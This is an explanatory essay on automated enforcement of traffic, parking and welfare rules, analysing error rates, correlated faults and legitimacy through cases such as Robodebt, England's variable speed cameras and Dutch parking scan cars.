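# Automated Enforcement by AI: Error Costs and Legitimacy

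## How automated enforcement works

In automated enforcement, machines do at least one of four tasks: detecting a violation, identifying who is responsible, deciding the case and imposing the penalty. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Governments also use machines to find parking offences, wrongly paid benefits, illegal pollution and cleared forest. The range of traffic offences that machines can detect has grown quickly. According to Traffic Technology Today, a trade magazine, in December 2025 Hanoi installed 1,837 cameras that detect 28 categories of violation, and an eight-camera pilot in Athens recorded roughly 40,000 violations in its first month.

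*Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (Hartzog, Conti and colleagues, 2015) divides automated enforcement into surveillance, analysis and action. A red-light camera system can do all three. The camera photographs a car that enters the junction on red, software reads the number plate and looks up the owner's address, and a printer produces the ticket for the post. Dividing the process into smaller steps makes mistakes easier to trace, since one step can fail while all the others work as designed.

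### The chain from rule to appeal

In an invented case, Ruth Keller drives to work on a winter morning in her brother's car. She has fastened her seatbelt, but a thick grey scarf hangs over it.

The law requires drivers to wear a seatbelt properly. A camera cannot apply that rule, so an engineer has to replace it with a test of whether the image shows a diagonal band running from the driver's shoulder to the opposite hip. Replacing a rule with a test involves choices that the statute left open. For instance, someone had to choose the grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds that, as Hartzog and colleagues note, red-light cameras often allow after the light changes.

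A camera on a roadside trailer then photographs every passing vehicle through the windscreen, including Keller's. Software checks each image against the test and scores how likely it is to show a violation. Keller's scarf hides the band, her score exceeds the threshold, and the software flags the image.

Next the system reads the number plate and looks up the car's owner in the vehicle register. The register lists Keller's brother, because it records who owns a car, not who was driving. Sometimes the system can't identify the owner at all. MAV Systems, a British camera manufacturer, estimates that 2 to 5 per cent of vehicles on typical UK roads, rising to 25 per cent in congestion charging zones, carry "ghost plates", which look normal to the eye but which the cameras can't read. MAV sells a product for catching such plates, which is a reason for some caution about its figures.

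A person or a system then decides whether the driver broke the rule. In Keller's case, an employee of the camera contractor looks at the photograph, sees no belt and forwards it to a police officer, who agrees. The police send a notice with a fine and demerit points to her brother, who names her as the driver, and they reissue it to her. She can appeal, but the only record of that moment is the photograph, which doesn't show her belt, and she has no evidence to counter it.

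Different organisations usually run different steps in this process. In the Australian state of Victoria, a government department is responsible for the phone and seatbelt cameras, the company Jenoptik operates the camera trailers and the software, a subcontractor does part of the image checking, and the police decide whether to issue a fine (Victorian Auditor-General's Office, *Reducing the Harm Caused by Distracted Drivers*, 2026).

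### How much the machine does alone

Systems with identical cameras can differ greatly in what they do after flagging a suspected violation. The delegation level is a four-grade scale of how much the machine does without a person.

1. **Detect only.** The machine records violations and no penalty follows. Victoria began this way: during a three-month trial from 31 March 2023, offenders received advisory letters.
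2. **Propose a sanction.** The machine picks out cases and a person decides each one. Victoria moved to this level on 1 July 2023, when the police began to issue fines and demerit points from the same cameras, and Queensland runs its own phone and seatbelt cameras on a similar pattern.
3. **Impose a sanction open to appeal.** The loss comes first and the affected person has to contest it. Calo and Citron's *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) describes American benefit systems that cut, denied or ended people's payments without explanation, sometimes because programmers had coded the rules wrongly. Brazil's embargoes on land that satellites show as newly cleared sit close to this level, since they restrict the landholder before anyone has decided on guilt.
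4. **Block the act outright.** The machine makes the violation impossible, or tries to. QChat, a chatbot for Queensland government staff, has safeguards that detect and refuse requests for harmful or illegal content, according to the Queensland Audit Office, in *Managing the ethical risks of artificial intelligence* (2025). There is no fine and no case to decide, because the forbidden answer never appears.

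The level of automation doesn't depend on how sophisticated the machine is. A simple radar unit wired to a printer can impose sanctions, while a very capable AI system might only write reports. A system's formal level can also overstate how much humans do. Hartzog and colleagues sketch a red-light system that identifies the car, retrieves the driving record, adjudicates and mails the citation, with only a cursory look by an official. The machine in practice decides every case, even though the decision is formally the official's.

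### Measuring, classifying and interpreting

Radar and laser-based lidar measure a vehicle's speed, a physical quantity that can be compared directly with the legal limit. An inspector can check the device against a more accurate instrument, which makes speed enforcement easier to verify than most other kinds.

Measuring devices still fail, and one fault can produce the same mistake in many cases at once, which is called correlated error. Cunningham (2026) reports in *C&AG* that faults in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. In England, a challenge to one speeding case on the M5 motorway led the roads agency to discover a national problem in how cameras respond to changes in variable speed limits. Ames (2026), in *Speed camera go-slow continues*, quotes a minister's count of 154 affected cameras. Jervis (2026) reports in *154 speed cameras deactivated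 as drivers are wrongly fined* that the Home Office revoked the camera model's approval in November. The problem was in the link between the cameras and the signs, so accurate speed readings alone could not prevent it.

No instrument can measure whether a driver is holding a phone, so the usual check on an image classifier is a person's opinion of the same photograph. Jenoptik's staff may reject a photograph when they cannot tell whether the driver is holding a phone or some other object. The software performs a narrow task and applies the same fixed test to every image, and the Victorian auditors distinguish it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. Many new installations combine classifiers with measuring instruments. In Abu Dhabi, lidar units map six lanes of traffic with laser pulses, while an AI component separates vehicles from pedestrians and cyclists to reduce false triggers.

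AI agents are programs that pursue goals over an extended period with little or no supervision, adapting as circumstances change. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) suggests that governments could authorise them to watch camera feeds and issue citations, and might in time let them choose which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Engineers write the test for a seatbelt camera in advance, and anyone with access can inspect it. An agent enforcing a rule such as "take reasonable care not to harm the river" would have to work out what the rule requires in each new case. This would let machines enforce far more law, but auditors would have no fixed test to examine. The agent's decisions may not be repeatable either. The Queensland auditors warn that generative systems can behave unpredictably and give different outputs each time someone uses them.

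### Counting errors

A false positive is a compliant person or firm, such as Keller, that the system treats as a violator. A false negative is a violation that the system misses. In a hypothetical example, a camera with no human reviewers checks 100,000 drivers, of whom 500 are not wearing a seat belt.

| | Fined | Not fined | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbelted drivers | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Belted drivers | 199 | 99,301 | 99,500 |
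| Total | 649 | 99,351 | 100,000 |

There are 199 false positives and 50 false negatives. The base rate, the share of checked cases that are violations, is 500 in 100,000, or 0.5 per cent. The false positive rate, the share of compliant cases that the system sanctions, is 199 in 99,500, or 0.2 per cent. The false discovery rate, the share of sanctions that are wrong, is 199 in 649, or about 31 per cent.

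Both percentages describe the same machine on the same morning. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that the camera leaves 99.8 per cent of law-abiding drivers alone, and a newspaper could truthfully report that nearly a third of its fines are mistakes. The gap arises because belted drivers outnumber unbelted ones by 199 to 1, so that a tiny error rate among them yields a pile of wrong fines comparable in size to the pile of right ones. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false positive rate and *d* the share of real violations that the system catches, then

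false discovery rate = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *d* *b*].

With *f* at 0.002 and *d* at 0.9, as in the table, raising the base rate from 0.5 to 5 per cent lowers the false discovery rate from 31 to 4 per cent.

The Victorian auditors cite government figures according to which 0.69 per cent of road users broke the phone and seatbelt laws in July to September 2023, and 0.47 per cent two years later. Using these as base rates in the formula, with the invented camera's error rates, raises the share of wrong fines from 24 to 32 per cent. The camera has not changed, but when fewer drivers break the law, a larger share of the fines are errors. Victoria's actual fines pass through several human checks, so these percentages don't measure how many of them are wrong. The calculation does show why a system needs fresh testing as compliance improves.

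The base rate is hard to know. Between July 2023 and September 2025, Victoria's cameras photographed 31.4 million vehicles and the police issued 188,493 fines, a rate of 0.6 per cent. This is so close to the published rates of non-compliance that those rates presumably count only the offences the system caught. Finding the missed offences would mean rechecking images the software has cleared, but Victoria's privacy rules require their deletion within 24 hours, or within six months if the operators need them for monitoring. Deletion protects innocent drivers' privacy but makes the system's false negatives harder to measure. In 2025 the department held some images for longer than the rules allow while it assessed the software's accuracy.

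### Legality, acceptance and legitimacy

Even a system that made no errors would leave other questions open, and the word "legitimate" tends to blur them. In *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, Fallon (2005) separates the word's legal, sociological and moral senses. The corresponding terms here are legality, which means that the enforcer has complied with the law; public acceptance, which means that people put up with the enforcer; and legitimacy, which means that the enforcer has the right to impose its sanctions.

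An Italian court can void a speeding fine without finding any error in the camera's reading. A camera in Treviso recorded a motorist at 97 km/h in a 90 km/h zone. The Court of Cassation held the fine void because the device had ministerial approval but lacked the separate certification that the law required, as Maciocchi reports in *Fine void if the speed camera is only approved but not homologated*. Italy has since switched off about 850 cameras under new certification rules, according to The Connexion's *Italy deactivates 850 speed cameras after new rules expose compliance issues*.

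Acceptance is an attitude, which surveys can measure. The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" in this sense, to mean the belief of the governed in an authority. In the normative sense, an authority is legitimate if its power is in fact justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains both senses. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) argue in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* that acceptance and justification are especially likely to diverge when decisions are automated, because people grow used to systems they meet every day and because computation gives an impression of objectivity.

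Stone and Mittelstadt also insist that accuracy, fairness and efficiency cannot stand in for legitimacy, which concerns why a person or body holds a power rather than how they use it. If a retired engineer set up a radar gun at home and sent fines to speeding drivers, the drivers would owe nothing, even if every reading were correct and the whole street approved. A statute could make this legal by licensing private citizens to fine one another, but whether they ought to have that power would still be open to question.

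### The case for delegation

The most obvious reason to automate enforcement is coverage. Kolt observes that because of human limits, officials now detect only some violations and pursue only some of those. No police force could have stationed enough officers to look into 31.4 million vehicles, and the independent evaluation found Victoria's program effective at catching offences on a large scale.

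Once a camera and its software exist, checking one more car costs almost nothing, and staff review only the few images the software flags. Hartzog and colleagues cite a patrol robot that could scan 1,500 number plates a minute at an estimated $6.25 an hour, less than the US federal minimum wage.

Automated enforcement can also make treatment more equal. An officer chooses whom to stop and whom to let off with a warning, and may choose by accent, skin colour or acquaintance. A camera that photographs every vehicle and applies the same test to each removes that choice, though the software may still err more often for some people than for others. The camera also checks only the vehicles that pass it, and people decide where to put it. In Victoria, the police marked 90 per cent of their recommended sites as having a history of relevant accidents, but auditors found no accident records for 15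 of the 33 sites they sampled.

Drivers cannot bribe a camera, which is a large gain where roadside extortion is common. But anyone who can cancel a fine, alter the register or choose the camera sites could still take bribes.

Hartzog and colleagues accept that automation is cheap and efficient, and resist it partly for that reason. Legislators wrote many laws on the assumption that the police would overlook most small breaches, so enforcing every breach makes the law harsher than they intended. Hartzog and colleagues propose "conserving" inefficiency, which means that whoever automates one stage of enforcement should deliberately keep human judgement, and some friction, in another. This can lead to unequal treatment, because an officer who can spare a driver rushing to a hospital can also spare a friend. For excuses they can foresee, legislators could instead write the leniency into the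 rule, as a tolerance above the speed limit or a warning for a first offence, so that every driver would get it.

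## Errors in turning a legal rule into a machine test

Leniency in a statute benefits drivers only if a programmer includes it in the code. The machine applies the coded test, and wherever that test differs from the law, the result is wrong however good the sensors are. Sometimes the code contains the wrong rule altogether, and sometimes it lacks an exception. Dutch scan cars, for example, photograph the number plates of parked vehicles but cannot tell that a driver is only unloading. The code may also hold an outdated limit. If a council raises a speed limit from 30 to 50 km/h and nobody updates the camera, it will flag every driver who passes at 45, even though the radar measures their speed correctly.

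### One speed limit, 52 programs

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to code, since enforcing it means comparing two numbers. Speeding is also a strict liability offence, so the driver's reasons don't matter, as the Oxford University blog Practical Ethics notes in discussing an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti. Hartzog and Conti presented the resulting paper, *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, at a Stanford conference on robotics and law (Robohub, *We Robot Conference*, 2013).

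The experimenters fitted a sensor to a car and recorded its speed over an hour-long commute. They gave the data to 52 programmers, who each worked alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The experimenters told one group to enforce the letter of the law and another to enforce its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that they had put through legal review. For the same drive, the programs' output ranged from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Programmers who followed the letter issued far more tickets than those who followed the intent. The specification narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

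Much of the spread arose because speeding laws rarely specify how long one offence lasts. This hardly matters when a police officer takes a reading with a speed gun and stops the car, but if a sensor records continuously, the programmer has to decide. In Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the experimenters ask whether each reading above the limit is a separate offence or whether a run of consecutive readings is a single one.

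In an invented example, a car's speed in a 50 km/h zone is recorded once a second for twelve readings: 49, 51, 52, 51, 50, 51, 53, 56, 54, 51, 49 and 48. A program that tickets every reading above 50 issues eight tickets. One that tickets every unbroken run above 50 issues two, because the reading of 50 separates two runs. One that allows a 10 per cent tolerance issues one, for the reading of 56. One that requires ten continuous seconds of speeding issues none. All four programs use the same accurate data, and a lawyer could defend at least three of them.

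The experiment used a single drive and programmers without legal training, whereas a real agency would have lawyers and a testing process. The third group's conditions were closest to an agency's, and its members still disagreed. An agency would also deploy only one program, so drivers would never see the other 51 answers, and the one they got would look like the plain meaning of the law.

### Robodebt

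Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people. The Department of Human Services designed it to recover welfare benefits overpaid since the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by APRA, the country's financial regulator. The benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office held totals that employers had reported for longer periods, often a whole year. The system divided each total evenly among the fortnights in the period. If the average was higher than what a recipient could earn in a fortnight before losing any benefit, the system recorded an overpayment and raised a debt.

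A simplified benefit illustrates the effect. Recipients can earn A$150 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and they lose 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. Hannah Lowe, an invented student, receives A$500 a fortnight in benefit for the 13 fortnights from July to December and earns nothing. She then graduates, gives up the benefit and works from January to June for A$1,600 a fortnight, or A$20,800 in all. She owes nothing because she had no earnings while she was on the benefit.

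Her employer's return gives the whole tax year as her period of employment. The system therefore spreads A$20,800 over 26 fortnights and assigns her A$800 in each. For each fortnight on the benefit, it calculates that she should have lost half of A$650, or A$325. Over 13 fortnights this comes to a debt of A$4,225. In general, if *Y* is the year's income, *m* the number of fortnights on the benefit, *F* the amount a recipient may earn freely and *t* the share of each further dollar that the benefit loses, then

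invented debt = *m* × *t* × (*Y*/26 − *F*),

for anyone who earned nothing while on the benefit and whose average lies between *F* and the income at which the benefit runs out. Nothing in the formula refers to what Hannah earned in the fortnights for which she supposedly owes money.

The calculation is correct for someone who earns the same wage all year, because the average equals their actual pay. An expert who reported to the royal commission on the scheme explains in The Conversation that earnings are unlikely to be this stable for people without standard full-time hours. The assumption fails for students in particular, because the Australian tax year and academic year don't coincide. The method was therefore least reliable for many of the people most likely to claim benefits.

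Robodebt's use of income averaging was unlawful because the agency could claim back a past payment only if it was satisfied that the person had been overpaid in that particular fortnight. A lawyer quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, points out that an annual figure cannot establish this. Officials had used averaging before Robodebt, but relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt, the average could be the only evidence, and recipients had to disprove the debt.

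From July 2015 to November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income. The following year it decided to reduce to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Some of the people whose debts were cleared had presumably been overpaid, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed.

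The class action took much longer to finish. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a settlement of A$112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The A$1.2 billion often reported in the press also counts refunds and cancelled debts. The royal commission then uncovered new evidence, and in September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the court approved a new settlement, under which the government pays a further A$475 million in compensation, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 registered claimants will share it, receiving an average of A$3,800 each. The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at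 more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds all the debts it had raised.

A test case like Hannah's would have exposed the fault before launch, but it is less clear that this would have stopped the scheme. Testing a rule before launch protects people only if somebody is willing to act on a bad result, and the Robodebt software did what officials wanted. The royal commission heard evidence that bureaucrats ignored serious questions and advice about legality. The summary at the head of the judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026) lists "knowledge of or reckless indifference to such unlawfulness" among the matters in the case.

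### England's variable speed cameras

On some English motorways, electronic signs change the speed limit with the traffic, and cameras enforce whichever limit applies. Drivers need time to react, so the system is supposed to allow a ten-second grace period after each change, according to *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!*, a commentary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell. This works only if the camera registers the new limit at the same time as the sign displays it.

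After a camera upgrade that began in 2019, the cameras sometimes applied a different speed limit from the one shown on the signs. *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, a statement to Parliament by the minister Lightwood in December 2025, described a slight delay between the two systems. Suppose a limit drops from 60 to 40 mph and the sign changes four seconds after the camera does. A driver who should have ten seconds to slow down then has six. In other cases, the limit had already changed when the camera recorded the driver as speeding. If it had risen from 40 to 60 mph, for instance, a camera still applying the old limit would flag a driver lawfully doing 55.

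National Highways, the state-owned company that runs these roads, counted about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021 out of roughly 6 million on the affected cameras, or about one in 2,300. Some never led to a penalty, so fewer than 2,650 drivers were wrongly penalised. The 154 cameras were spread over 22 police force areas, according to an independent review by Tracey Westall that Ames quotes. On average, each camera produced a wrong activation about once every three months, and each police force received about one a fortnight among thousands of correct ones.

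The police were supposed to catch mistakes, since under the government's guidance, *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*, they examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute. But an officer cannot tell from the speed and limit on a camera record that the sign showed something else. The technical checks had a similar gap, because an inspector could pass the camera and the sign separately and still miss the problem. When a peer asked how the government audits enforcement cameras, the transport minister Lord Hendy replied that there was an audit process, but that this problem had come from "the interaction of two systems" (Hansard, 2026).

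A challenge to one speeding case on the M5 led to the discovery of the fault. National Highways told the Department for Transport about it on 10 September 2025, and reported on 13 October that the problem was national. Four days later it instructed its supplier to stop sending variable-speed data to the police. The company could have acted sooner, since the Westall review found that it had first learned of an issue in January 2025. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) reports that the review identified ten missed opportunities. The causes listed in the review included incorrect assumptions about the scale of the fault and "voices not heard". The public learned of the fault only in December, because ministers did not want to weaken confidence in the cameras before a solution was ready.

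The National Police Chiefs' Council told all the affected forces to cancel their cases in progress, including those the fault had not affected. Tens of thousands of drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, and the police dropped thousands of older fixed penalties and prosecutions. If errors were as common among these cases as among all activations, about nine in every 20,000 would have been wrong.

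The blanket cancellation is open to question because it let off all the drivers, almost all of whom had probably been speeding. But each prosecution relied on the camera's record, and the drivers could not check when the sign had changed. National Highways eventually identified the wrong activations from its data and developed a check to screen new cases. If that check had been running from the start, the police could have cancelled only the affected cases.

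The check did not keep the cameras in use. In December 2025 ministers announced that the Home Office had approved a solution, but in October 2026 Ames reported that it was still not in place. On 17 November the roads minister, Justin Madders, told Parliament that extensive testing had uncovered a potential further fault from the same 2019 upgrade. The Home Office decided to revoke the cameras' type approval, the official certification they needed to be used for enforcement. In the statement, which Ames quotes, Madders added that National Highways was ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. The operator could no longer use any of the 154 cameras for enforcement, although the known errors had affected fewer than one activation in a thousand.

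### Fines without legal authority

In November 2025, the Australian Capital Territory began using AI-assisted cameras to detect seatbelt offences. The legal instrument authorising the cameras for traffic enforcement did not cover seatbelts because officials had failed to update it. 4X4 Australia, a motoring magazine, reports that this put about 13,000 fines in doubt. Drivers had already paid or otherwise resolved around 6,500 of them when the mistake came to light. The government paused the fines, corrected the instrument and resumed them.

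There is no evidence that the cameras misread the images. All 13,000 drivers may have been unbelted, so the programme may have produced no false positives, yet its fines were still open to challenge. An accuracy test could not have found either this fault or the missing certification in Italy's Treviso speed camera case.

The territory's government is considering legislation to validate the old fines retrospectively. This would not punish any driver for something that was lawful at the time, because the duty to wear a seatbelt applied all along. But the authorisation requirement exists to limit what the government may do with its cameras. If the legislature validates the fines after each breach, officials have less reason to check their powers before they switch on a new function. Validation would also take away a defence that some drivers could have used.

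A speed limit can also be legally invalid. In November 2026, BriefTea's *Court finds A20 40mph limit was invalid, putting 66,000 fines in doubt*, a digest of a GB News report, described such a case on a road between Sidcup and Swanley, on the edge of London. Each fine was £100 with three penalty points, and some drivers faced losing their licences or jobs. Such a fine is a false positive if the driver kept to the limit that legally applied, even though the camera, signs and database all had the limit as 40mph.

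### Correlated error

These cases had different causes, but in each of them many penalties depended on a single formula, clock, legal instrument or speed limit. Police officers also make mistakes, but these usually differ from one officer to another. If one officer misreads a number plate and another misjudges a junction, neither mistake casts doubt on the other tickets issued that week.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a system issues 100,000 fines a year and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong, so that the average is 100 wrong fines a year. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 10, and nearly every year brings between 70 and 130 wrong fines. If errors share causes, the variance of the yearly count is

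*n* *p* (1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*],

where *n* is the number of fines, *p* the chance that any one is wrong and *r* the correlation between the errors in any two fines. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to about 316. The average is still 100 and the count cannot fall below zero, so the typical pattern is a run of fairly clean years and then one with many hundreds or even thousands of wrong fines. An audit in a clean year would find very little and would say almost nothing about the next.

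A fault in approval or authorisation can void far more penalties than were wrong, because it applies to a whole class of devices at once, whereas a court can void one officer's ticket and leave the others standing. In November 2026, police in South Australia withdrew 8,000 speeding fines worth A$4.7 million over a compliance problem in their mobile cameras, according to Cedar News' *Technical issue leads SA Police to withdraw 8,000 speeding fines* (2026). Even a correct error rate therefore understates the risk to a programme, including England's, whose cameras had a very low error rate.

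One advantage of correlated errors is that a single discovery can correct them all, whereas scattered errors come to light only if each driver objects. The M5 challenge led to refunds for drivers who had never suspected a mistake. Such a correction is possible only if the operator treats an odd case as possible evidence of a wider fault and has kept the records to trace it. For variable speed limits, the operator needs separate, timed records of the limit the sign showed and the limit the camera applied.

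Operators can also limit how far a fault spreads. They can run a new version of the software beside the old one, compare the results and investigate every difference before any fines go out. They can then introduce the new version at a few sites, so that any remaining fault affects only the drivers there. For a while, drivers at different sites would face slightly different tests, which gives up some of the equal treatment that makes automated enforcement attractive. Neither precaution would have helped in Canberra, where the software worked and finding the error required reading the legal instrument.

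## How often automated sanctions are wrong

England's faulty motorway cameras went wrong about once in 2,300 activations. National Highways could calculate this rate because it had data from both the signs and the cameras. Few enforcers hold an independent record of what happened, so most published error rates are estimates that depend heavily on what the enforcer counts as an error and on who complains.

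### Dutch scan cars

At least 40 Dutch municipalities use cars fitted with cameras to photograph the number plates of parked cars. Software reads each plate and looks it up in a national register of parking payments and permits. If the register shows no right to park, an employee examines the images, or in some places the parked car itself, and decides whether to issue a fine. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving* (2026), by Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, estimates that the camera cars make 250 to 375 million scans a year. The scans lead to 3 to 5 million fines, of which more than 10 per cent are wrong.

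The authority illustrates the problem with 1,000 scans. In the municipalities it surveyed, 1,000 scans lead on average to 11 fines. Two of the 11 drivers object and one of them wins. The authority then supposes that one other driver did nothing wrong but never objected. That makes two wrong fines in 1,000 scans, a false positive rate (*f*) of about 0.2 per cent. The other nine fines are right. If the scan cars miss nobody, the base rate (*b*) is 0.9 per cent and the detection rate (*d*) is 1, so the formula for the false discovery rate gives

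(0.002 × 0.991) / (0.002 × 0.991 + 1 × 0.009) ≈ 0.18.

About 18 per cent of the fines are wrong. The authority puts the figure at 15 per cent because it uses national totals. It takes 0.2 per cent of 370 million scans, which is roughly 750,000 wrong fines, and divides that by as many as 5 million fines. Its percentage is lower because those totals imply about 13 fines per 1,000 scans instead of 11. The numbers are rough, but on either calculation the share of fines that are wrong is far higher than the 0.2 per cent of scans that lead to a wrong fine.

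A system that fines few people will almost always have a low false positive rate. If it issues 11 fines per 1,000 scans and all 11 are wrong, the rate is still only about 1.1 per cent. When nine in every 1,000 scans are real violations, keeping wrong fines to 1 per cent of all fines would require a false positive rate of about 0.009 per cent, or one wrongly fined car in roughly 11,000 compliant ones.

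### Where the 10 per cent comes from

The authority approached ten municipalities, and the nine that use scan cars completed its survey. It scaled up the reported figures by population to cover the 40 largest municipalities, with a margin of about 20 per cent. It estimates that drivers lodge 500,000 to 750,000 objections a year and win 300,000 to 450,000 of them, so about 10 per cent of all fines are overturned. Some wrongly fined drivers pay without objecting, so the authority expects the true share of wrongful fines to be higher.

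How much higher depends on a quantity that nobody has measured. If *u* is the share of all fines that municipalities annul as wrong, and *c* is the share of wrongly fined drivers who object and win, then

false discovery rate = *u* / *c*.

With *u* at 10 per cent, the result is 11 per cent if nine in ten of these drivers win, 20 per cent if half do and 40 per cent if a quarter do. The figures of 15 and 18 per cent therefore depend on a guess about the drivers who do not object. The count of upheld objections may also be too high, because in a few municipalities it includes fines annulled for other reasons.

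A person had approved every fine covered in DutchNews' *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026), so the figure is an error rate for the whole process, including the human check. The article attributes the errors to the technology.

The survey also cannot show whether scan cars make more mistakes than officers on foot. Officers may well get fewer fines wrong, because they can walk round a car and notice that the driver is unloading. The authority concedes that its data are too incomplete for a comparison, yet it concludes that scan cars have sharply increased the share of wrong fines, which its figures don't support. The figures do make it likely that the number of wrong fines has grown, since scan cars check far more vehicles. The national government has no better data. In *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Schilder*, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), told parliament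 that wrong parking fines were primarily a local matter, and did not know which municipalities used scan cars or since when.

### Why plate-reading accuracy misled municipalities

Municipalities often judged the whole process by how accurately the cameras read number plates. The cameras do this very well, but a correct reading identifies only the car. The fine is right only if the driver had to pay and didn't, which depends on the register and on facts that a photograph may not show. The driver may be unloading or waiting for a passenger. The municipality may have failed to record a permit holder's new plate. A payment may be missing because a computer system was down during the scan, so some operators repeat the look-up at night.

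When the error rates of separate steps are small, the total error rate is roughly their sum. Suppose that misread plates cause wrong fines for 1 in 10,000 compliant cars, and all other causes account for another 19. A perfect plate reader would then lower the false positive rate only from 0.2 to 0.19 per cent. Misreadings can still be hard on drivers, who may be fined for parking on a street where they have never parked because someone else's plate is dented. But if most wrong fines have other causes, a municipality that tests only the plate reader will miss most of them.

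### Western Australia, New York and Athens

In October 2025, Western Australia began fining drivers using cameras that photograph the inside of vehicles from above. Software screens every image, and at least two people independently review each suspected offence, according to the WA Government's *Safety cameras*. In the first six months, the state issued more than 53,000 seatbelt fines. Drivers appealed against 3,381 of them, and the state withdrew about 2,050, or just under 4 per cent of all the seatbelt fines, as Bunch reports in *AI-camera traffic fines withdrawn after drivers appeal*. A later count in WhichCar gives about 5,700 overturned out of more than 81,000, or 7 per cent. The share tends to rise as the state works through appeals, and news of successful appeals may encourage other drivers to try, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean the cameras got worse.

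The images behind many of these fines may have been accurate. Police found it hard to prove that drivers knew their passengers were not properly belted, for instance when a child had slipped the sash under one arm for a moment. The road safety minister, Reece Whitby, explained in Smy's *State waives over $1 million in fines from AI-assisted road safety cameras* that the state also waived some fines for people caught several times in quick succession, because they had not known about the cameras. Those drivers may all have broken the law. The 7 per cent therefore includes weak cases and acts of leniency as well as factual errors.

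Cameras on the Metropolitan Transportation Authority's (MTA) buses in New York detect vehicles blocking bus lanes and stops. In 2024 the system mistakenly ticketed about 3,800 vehicles on two routes. More than 870 of them were legally parked, according to NBC New York's *MTA's A.I. bus cameras issue thousands of mistaken parking violations*, because nobody had programmed the system to recognise the legal parking zones that interrupt one of the bus lanes. The system issued the other 3,000 or so tickets during a 60-day period in which drivers should have received only warnings, as Rose (2025) reports in *Transit systems turn to AI-powered cameras to catch drivers*. Most of those drivers had presumably blocked a bus lane, so their tickets were not strictly false positives, though they should not have had to pay. Route Fifty's *Human review, responsibility should be the 'core feature' of AI solutions*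 (2026) describes similar mistakes in Alameda, California, where cars parked legally away from a bus stop received $110 tickets.

The error rate in New York depends on which count of violations is used. NBC New York cites 530,000 since 2019, which would make the 3,800 mistakes 0.7 per cent of the total. MTA MHC++ Datathon's *Lost in Transit*, a data project, counts 1.46 million in 2024 alone, which gives 0.26 per cent. Both totals cover the whole network, but the known mistakes came from two routes, where the share must have been much higher. The city's automated cameras of all kinds issue more than 40,000 violations a day, so even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean more than 40 wrong tickets a day.

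According to leaked data reported in Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts*, cameras in Athens flagged about 13,000 violations in April and May 2026. Officers reviewed 5,500 of them and approved 400. Carscoops calls this a 3 per cent approval rate, but that counts the 7,500 unreviewed flags as rejections. Officers approved 7 per cent of the flags they reviewed.

Even that figure is misleading. Officers rejected 3,800 flags because the cameras had calculated average speeds, a method that Greek law does not yet provide for, and many of those drivers may well have been speeding. The remaining 1,300 rejections mostly concerned phones and seatbelts. The software mistook a vape for a phone, missed seatbelts against dark shirts and reported empty seats as unbelted passengers. If none of the 400 approved cases involved speeding, about three of the other flags were wrong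 for every one that was right.

According to official figures, the government confirmed 2,453 fines between late March and late May and accepted 52 of 420 objections, mostly for medical emergencies. That total is hard to reconcile with officers approving only 400 cases in April and May. Even if both sets of figures are correct, the leaked data describe the software's output before anyone checks it, while the official data describe the fines that remain afterwards. Very poor software can still lead to few wrong fines if reviewers are careful, though they will spend most of their time discarding its mistakes.

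### Ways of measuring error

Appeals are the cheapest source of error figures, because the enforcer already has the data.

| | Fines | Contested | Annulled | Annulled, as share of all fines | Annulled, as share of contested fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch scan cars, per year | 3–5 million | 500,000–750,000 | 300,000–450,000 | about 10% | about 60% |
| Western Australia, first six months | 53,000 | 3,381 | 2,050 | 4% | about 60% |
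| Athens, official figures | 2,453 | 420 | 52 | 2% | 12% |

If every annulled fine was wrong, the share of all fines that were annulled is a minimum for the false discovery rate. The share of contested fines that were annulled would equal the true rate only if drivers who did not object were wrongly fined as often as those who did, which is unlikely because people who know they broke the rule have less reason to object. For Western Australia, the appeals therefore give a range of 4 to about 60 per cent.

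Whitby told a radio interviewer that most people who accept the fine realise they did wrong. *AI Camera Fines Dropped* (2026) quotes a critic who points to the thousands who paid before the state withdrew identical fines. Both are probably right about some drivers, but the appeal figures cannot show how many drivers fit each description.

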